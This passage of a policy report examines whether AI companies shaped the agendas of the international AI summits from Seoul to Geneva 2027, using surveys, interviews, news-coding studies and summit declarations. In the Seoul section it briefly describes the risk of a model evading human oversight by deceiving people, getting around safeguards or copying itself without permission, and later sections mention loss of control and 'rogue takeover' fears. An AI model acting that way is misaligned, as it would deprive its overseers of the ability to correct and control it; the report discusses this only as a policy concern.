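| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 | +0.18 | Not reported | Not reported |
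| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not reported | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.07 |

As expected, the headlines made people more worried about existential risks. If the distraction hypothesis were correct, the six numbers in the last three columns would be negative, but only one is.

That figure comes from the May study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The result is uncertain because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four "significant" results on average. After they adjusted for this, the *p*-value for the drop was 0.051, just above the threshold. The larger June study found no drop. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval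 of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential risks to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence about members of the public who have just read a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a summit with eight sessions has to leave some topics out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

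### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues' interviews from January and February 2024 address the institutional question more directly. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but most of the examples had little to do with extinction. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race", or presenting safety as being in conflict with innovation. One researcher said the focus on generating text and images let companies avoid questions about policing, military uses and surveillance.

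Some companies instead played down the risk of extinction. According to one interviewee, executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that engineers who really understood AI were not afraid of it.

Other examples fit the critics' argument better. Interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety commitments, such as Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its most capable models, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private, as OpenAI had been in Brussels.

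Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry made little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The claim that companies wanted to burden rivals therefore had little support among these experts, although it was common in public debate.

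Interviews like these can reveal channels of influence that leave no public record, such as private dinners and meetings with congressional staff. They cannot show how often companies used each channel or whether it changed a policy, and interviewees can only infer executives' motives. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random and, before asking which mechanisms mattered most, showed them a table of possible ones that included agenda-setting. Nearly all of these experts (15 of 17) considered agenda-setting important, but this does not show that companies controlled most of the agenda.

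### Developers and other companies

"Industry" includes companies with very different interests. A developer might gain prestige from claims that its models could end civilisation, but a bank or supermarket that uses those models gains nothing from frightening its customers.

Saeri and colleagues found that large companies rarely mention extreme AI risks in public documents. They collected 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900, and checked them for 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of these risks. The risk they acknowledged most often was discrimination, at 41%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 35%. Only 2% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI acts against human goals or values.

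Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged more risks than other companies did, but their priorities were similar. The 100 largest companies included 13 of these developers, of which 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment. If the developers were using extreme risks to impress investors or divert attention from bias, one would expect nearly the reverse.

But the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that critics most often accuse, because neither was publicly listed. The documents also date from early 2026 or shortly before, and companies may tell investors something different from what they tell legislators. The study is better evidence about large companies in general than about the few developers whose leaders signed the extinction statement.

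Developers also disagreed with each other. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, criticised the Bletchley summit's focus on existential threats. Both made versions of the distraction argument, and both had a commercial interest in it. Meta, for example, released its models openly, and rules on catastrophic misuse might have restricted such releases. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of regulatory capture, since the accusation can serve the accuser's interests.

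## 2024–2026: the summits after Bletchley Park

The governments at Bletchley agreed to keep meeting, and they held three more summits by February 2026. Ministers gave their clearest description of catastrophic risk in Seoul in May 2024. The official statement from Paris in February 2025 barely mentioned the subject, and it did not return in New Delhi in February 2026. United Nations meetings took it up again later that year. Companies attended throughout, so their presence alone cannot explain why the subject faded and came back.

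### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government and company executives met online on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The hosts had kept safety as a goal and added innovation and inclusivity.

In their closing statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two severe risks. One was that a frontier model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was that a model could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The statement described how people might lose control of AI much more clearly than governments had at Bletchley, where they referred only to "unintended issues of control". China took part in the summit but did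 not sign.

Sixteen companies signed a separate set of commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish its approach before the next summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. Most of the companies had published something by the deadline.

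The firmest promise about catastrophic risk from any of the summits is therefore in a text that companies signed. Their signing suggests that they did not want the subject off the agenda, but they had little to lose, because each company set its own threshold and nobody could penalise it for a breach. Three months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have made similar duties legally binding.

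### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at over 1,000, compared with 100 at Bletchley. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Loss of control had no theme of its own, though it could have come under trust in AI.

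Material on loss of control was available to the organisers. Yoshua Bengio's group had published its international scientific report, which included a section on the subject, less than two weeks earlier.

About 60 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed the final statement. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophe.

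The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not do enough on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, officials should wonder whether the public or the company would benefit. Many critics of the industry had made a similar argument in 2023, but Vance used it to oppose regulation.

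Companies funded projects announced around the summit. Google and Salesforce were among the backers of Current AI, a new $400 million foundation for AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres. It is less clear how much companies paid towards the summit itself.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit "a missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to pay more attention to the security risks of advanced AI. He had a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation for safety, but he was still asking governments to put the risks back on the agenda.

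### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in what Alanoca and Okolo call a "global majority nation". It had 600,000 recorded participants, but this figure isn't comparable with those for earlier summits because the event was open to people without an invitation. The government organised preparatory work in seven groups. One covered safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, science, access to computing power and economic development.

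Alanoca and Okolo report that chief executives attended the summit on the fourth day, while civil society organisations were left out of the main discussions. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, raised this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day. On the same panel, the journalist Karen Hao warned that companies were gaining control over how people talk about AI. The summit's dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

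The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, mapped the summit's agenda. Alanoca and Okolo cite the mapping through an article by Amber Sinha in Tech Policy Press and do not give its counts. They say it confirmed that the organisers' commitment to "democratization" had left little room for redistributing power and value or for holding anyone accountable. These are the concerns of people who worry about present-day harms, so the mapping is evidence that the agenda favoured companies, but not that the organisers had removed loss of control from it to please companies.

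Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the closing declaration. In it, they called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary measures to achieve it, but did not mention human extinction or loss of control. Developers also made new voluntary commitments to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they would not stop a company from deploying a dangerous model.

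| Summit | Hosts | Role of companies | Official focus | Severe risks in the governments' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea and the UK | Executives met leaders online; 16 companies signed safety commitments | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Speakers, investors and donors to a new foundation | Five themes, one of them trust | None named; praise for earlier summits |
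| New Delhi, 2026 | India | Chief executives on the main programme; new commitments on usage data and testing | Seven areas, one of them safe and trusted AI | None named; general wording on security and trust |

In New Delhi, some company leaders talked about extreme risks. Sam Altman told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and that the world urgently needed safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told reporters that research into AI's threats was urgent. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

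### Government competition or company pressure?

The hosts had their own reasons for moving from safety to action and impact. France wanted investment and a French rival to the American developers. India wanted "AI sovereignty", the ability of countries to build and control their own AI, and influence for "middle powers". A summit about catastrophic risk would have given most attention to the few countries with frontier models, which did not include India. Alanoca and Okolo see the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the Paris one, with both hosts moving away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

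The change began before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, as France had already chosen the summit's name and broad themes. American politics then made the change sharper, because the United States was unlikely to sign any declaration that emphasized safety once Trump took office. Britain, which had started the series, also changed its language. Three days after the Paris summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, although the institute went on studying chemical and biological risks.

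The best evidence for company pressure also comes from France. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, the part of the law most relevant to catastrophic risk. The French developer Mistral AI also opposed these rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Birhane and colleagues cite his move as an example of officials and companies exchanging staff. O also sat on the commission that advised the French government on AI strategy, alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Yann LeCun of Meta. The commission's co-chair, Anne Bouverot, became Macron's envoy for the summit.

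These companies could easily reach the summit's organisers, but it is not known whether they asked for a programme with less on extreme risks. LeCun had publicly doubted such risks for years, so he might have given the same advice if he had worked for a university.

On balance, competition between governments explains the change better than company influence does. It explains why two hosts with different industries moved in the same direction, and why the United States resisted even general language. Company influence is harder to support as an explanation because the companies wanted opposite things. Anthropic asked for more attention to extreme risks, while Meta and Mistral had reasons to prefer less. But the two causes overlap when a government aims to help its own companies. Letters between Mistral or Meta and Bouverot's team about the summit's themes could change this judgement, especially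 if an early draft of the programme had included loss of control.

### Counting influence in news reports

Birhane and colleagues also compared the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits in their count of 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. Their list had 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying to bribery. Articles from the periods around the Bletchley and Seoul summits averaged about two mechanisms each, and those from around the Paris summit averaged about three. The Bletchley period also covered the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

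The sample does not support the strong conclusion that company influence grew as safety disappeared from the agenda, although the results seem to point that way. The researchers chose 25 articles at random from 100 that members of the group had shared. The other 75 came from Reuters, and the researchers used only these to compare the summits. The two sets gave very different results.

| Measure | 25 articles shared by researchers | 75 Reuters articles |
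|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article, on average | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that showed lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that showed a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was 13 times as common in one set as in the other, so the figures depend heavily on who picks the articles. The Reuters set also has a selection problem. The researchers began with 24,629 search results and kept Reuters articles whose titles contained at least one word from a list that included "summit" and "regulat", but also "openai", "google", "meta", "microsoft" and "musk". Articles with a company in the title are more likely to describe something a company did.

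The name "Musk" could have affected the comparison between periods. During the third period, January to March 2025, Musk was working for the Trump administration while still running his companies. Reports on his conflicts of interest would have passed the filter and could have raised the count even if they were unrelated to the Paris summit.

Two coders read each article independently, and they also disagreed often. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is reasonable, but the final figures reflect a lot of negotiation between people who had worked on the list together.

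Corporate sponsorship of events is one of the 27 mechanisms, though Birhane and colleagues give no figure for it in their discussion of the results. Their categories also do not separate influence that plays down a risk from influence that promotes it, the distinction that matters most here, and both can raise the total. A company that dismissed the danger of superintelligence could count under "undermining risks", while one that warned about it could count under "hyping technologies", which covers speculative claims about AI's abilities.

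The study is more useful on the link between companies and governments. One mechanism is a government adopting industry's framing of an issue. This most often appeared alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles. If officials in Paris and New Delhi had learned partly from companies to think of AI as a race, some of the apparent competition between governments would be company influence. News reports can show that officials and companies used the same argument, but not who had it first.

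Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether these mechanisms correlate with regulation or affect it. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes a similar caution, then a comment that attempts at capture "certainly" seem to hint that citizens are losing influence. The group's main laboratory receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group, among others, so this research too has funders with an interest in AI policy.

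### The 2025 keynote at AI for Good

In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, the study's first author, gave a keynote at AI for Good, the annual Geneva summit hosted by the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. By her account, organisers went through her slides with her shortly beforehand and asked her to change them or cancel the talk.

She said she had to remove references to Israel and Palestine and replace the word "genocide" with "war crimes". She also had to cut a slide about Meta's alleged use of pirated material to train its models, along with company names and logos elsewhere. She gave the shortened talk and published both versions of the slides. The ITU responded that speakers were welcome to share their personal views about the role of technology in society, but it did not deny asking for the cuts.

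This is much more direct evidence than a count of topics, because two versions of the same talk exist and the speaker has described what happened between them. It shows that an organiser with company supporters was willing to remove criticism of a company. But there is no sign that Meta or a sponsor asked for the removal. The organiser may have anticipated a complaint, as in the Brazilian conference that cancelled its debate on childhood obesity.

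The other changes suggest a pressure other than sponsorship. The ITU's members are states, so its staff would have had reason to worry about a keynote that accused one of them of genocide, whoever was paying for the event. An organiser might also have had a general rule against naming countries or companies. None of the disputed slides was about extinction or loss of control, so the case shows one way to remove content from a meeting, but not that anyone used it to exclude discussion of catastrophic risk.

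Alanoca and Okolo use the case as an example of corporate capture and add that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 event came from technology companies. Attendance grew from about 500 in 2017 to 11,000 in 2025. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists themes for the 2026 summit, including health, food, education, transport, the future of work, and AI policy and standards. Most of these follow from the summit's original purpose of using AI for development.

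### The United Nations returns to the subject

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the dialogue's central question was whether AI could benefit everyone safely and fairly without causing "catastrophic harm". Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society took part.

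Official speakers who warned about AI did not necessarily have loss of control in mind. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries that promote freedom online, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as the threats to recognise, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Partnership on AI held its own forum nearby, where it presented a registry of responsible AI projects and a report on progress. The speakers came from Google, the Swiss government, a global trade union and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

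By September the emphasis had changed. Euronews reported that AI developers were stepping up calls for a slowdown as fears of a rogue takeover grew (*AI makers step up calls for a slowdown*, 2026). Nine days later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that nobody could ignore warnings from people on the front lines of AI that its development was outpacing understanding of the risks (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). In 2023, Sunak had also cited similar warnings from developers to explain his interest in the subject.

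National leaders also called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed these calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), but argued that the urgency required practical solutions. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017. That count covers all concerns, including jobs and disinformation, so it shows that AI had become a major subject at the UN but not how many leaders worried about losing control of it.

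Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes two appeals that provide better evidence. Norway and Finland called for control of frontier AI models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their appeal by November. At a later summit, Macron, who had also hosted the AI Action Summit, got 17 states and ten AI developers to endorse another call.

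On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates attended, including people from technology companies, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). It is unclear who paid for the meeting. The hosts excluded military uses of AI from the discussions and planned no negotiated text, so there was no final declaration for companies to weaken.

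Loss of control was on the agenda. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper reported that Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

The summit's own call to action had a different emphasis. According to Xinhua, it asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Poorer countries had good reasons for this priority. Gill said that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries had six. Whatever its government thinks about superintelligence, a country with so little capacity may be unable to test a model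 or deal with an attack.

Guterres wanted governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he called existing protections fragmented. Gill stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, but it would not by itself require developers to stop any of their work.

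Rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, remained an obstacle. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the two countries moved further apart in the middle of that year. The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts to attend.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration had rejected global governance, but on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), executives at the meeting included Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google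 and Nvidia.

Sponsorship matters little here because the companies were parties to the agreement and the guests were their own executives, so they did not need to influence an organiser. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord mainly covers procedures rather than particular dangers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without assessing whether people could stop its most capable model. The accord's effect on the risk of losing control of AI will therefore depend on what the companies' controls must cover.

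The administration also started to use "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI, which creates a problem for studies that track agendas by counting words. In American documents from 2017, "superintelligence" referred to AI far beyond human ability, but in documents from late 2026 it could refer to chatbots for tax forms.

On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence could become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such an agreement would still leave the main decisions with companies, but it would address loss of control directly, which neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration did.

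### Who is paying for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss government has been unusually open about sponsorship. When it first considered hosting, the Swiss Federal Council expected to cover the costs from existing budgets, third-party contributions and sponsors. In August 2026 it estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promised, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that financial contributions would not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes".

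The Swiss pledge resembles FAccT's rule that sponsors have no say over papers or speakers, and it gives critics a standard to hold the organisers to. But it covers only money, and the similar statement that Coca-Cola prepared in 2012 was misleading. The pledge would be easier to check if the government also published the sponsors' names, the amounts they gave and any proposals they made for the programme.

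Influence is more likely to come through partners and consultations. In *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, digitalswitzerland, an association whose members include many companies, calls itself an official partner. It is drafting an AI action plan for Switzerland through a public process. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes the plan as "an instrumental tool in shaping an impactful agenda" for the summit. This is an open attempt to set the agenda, and it would not break a rule about financial contributions.

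ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises another consultation, which combined a roundtable with written submissions. Contributors wanted Switzerland to use its reputation for neutrality and produce practical tools that would remain useful after the summit. Both a test of whether people can shut down an advanced model and a template for buying software would fit that description.

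The official theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk, though "safe use" could include both. Some people in the Swiss debate would prefer to avoid discussing these risks. In *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, Digital Watch hopes the summit will move past "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration".

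Commercial conferences depend on sponsors more openly. Forum Global's *The International AI Summit 26* (2026) advertised sponsorship for a policy meeting in Brussels on 2 December 2026, with free entry for officials. Its main topics were sovereignty, computing infrastructure, standards and putting AI to use. The organisers also asked what would happen if AI advanced faster than the institutions needed to govern it, and what would happen if governments constrained it too tightly.

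The Geneva agenda is not final. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, says the two priorities leave room for new developments, and it plans preparatory events for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The 32 states that signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal could use these events to ask for a session on keeping frontier models under human control. If they do, the organisers' reply will be a much better test of their independence than the pledge about sponsors.
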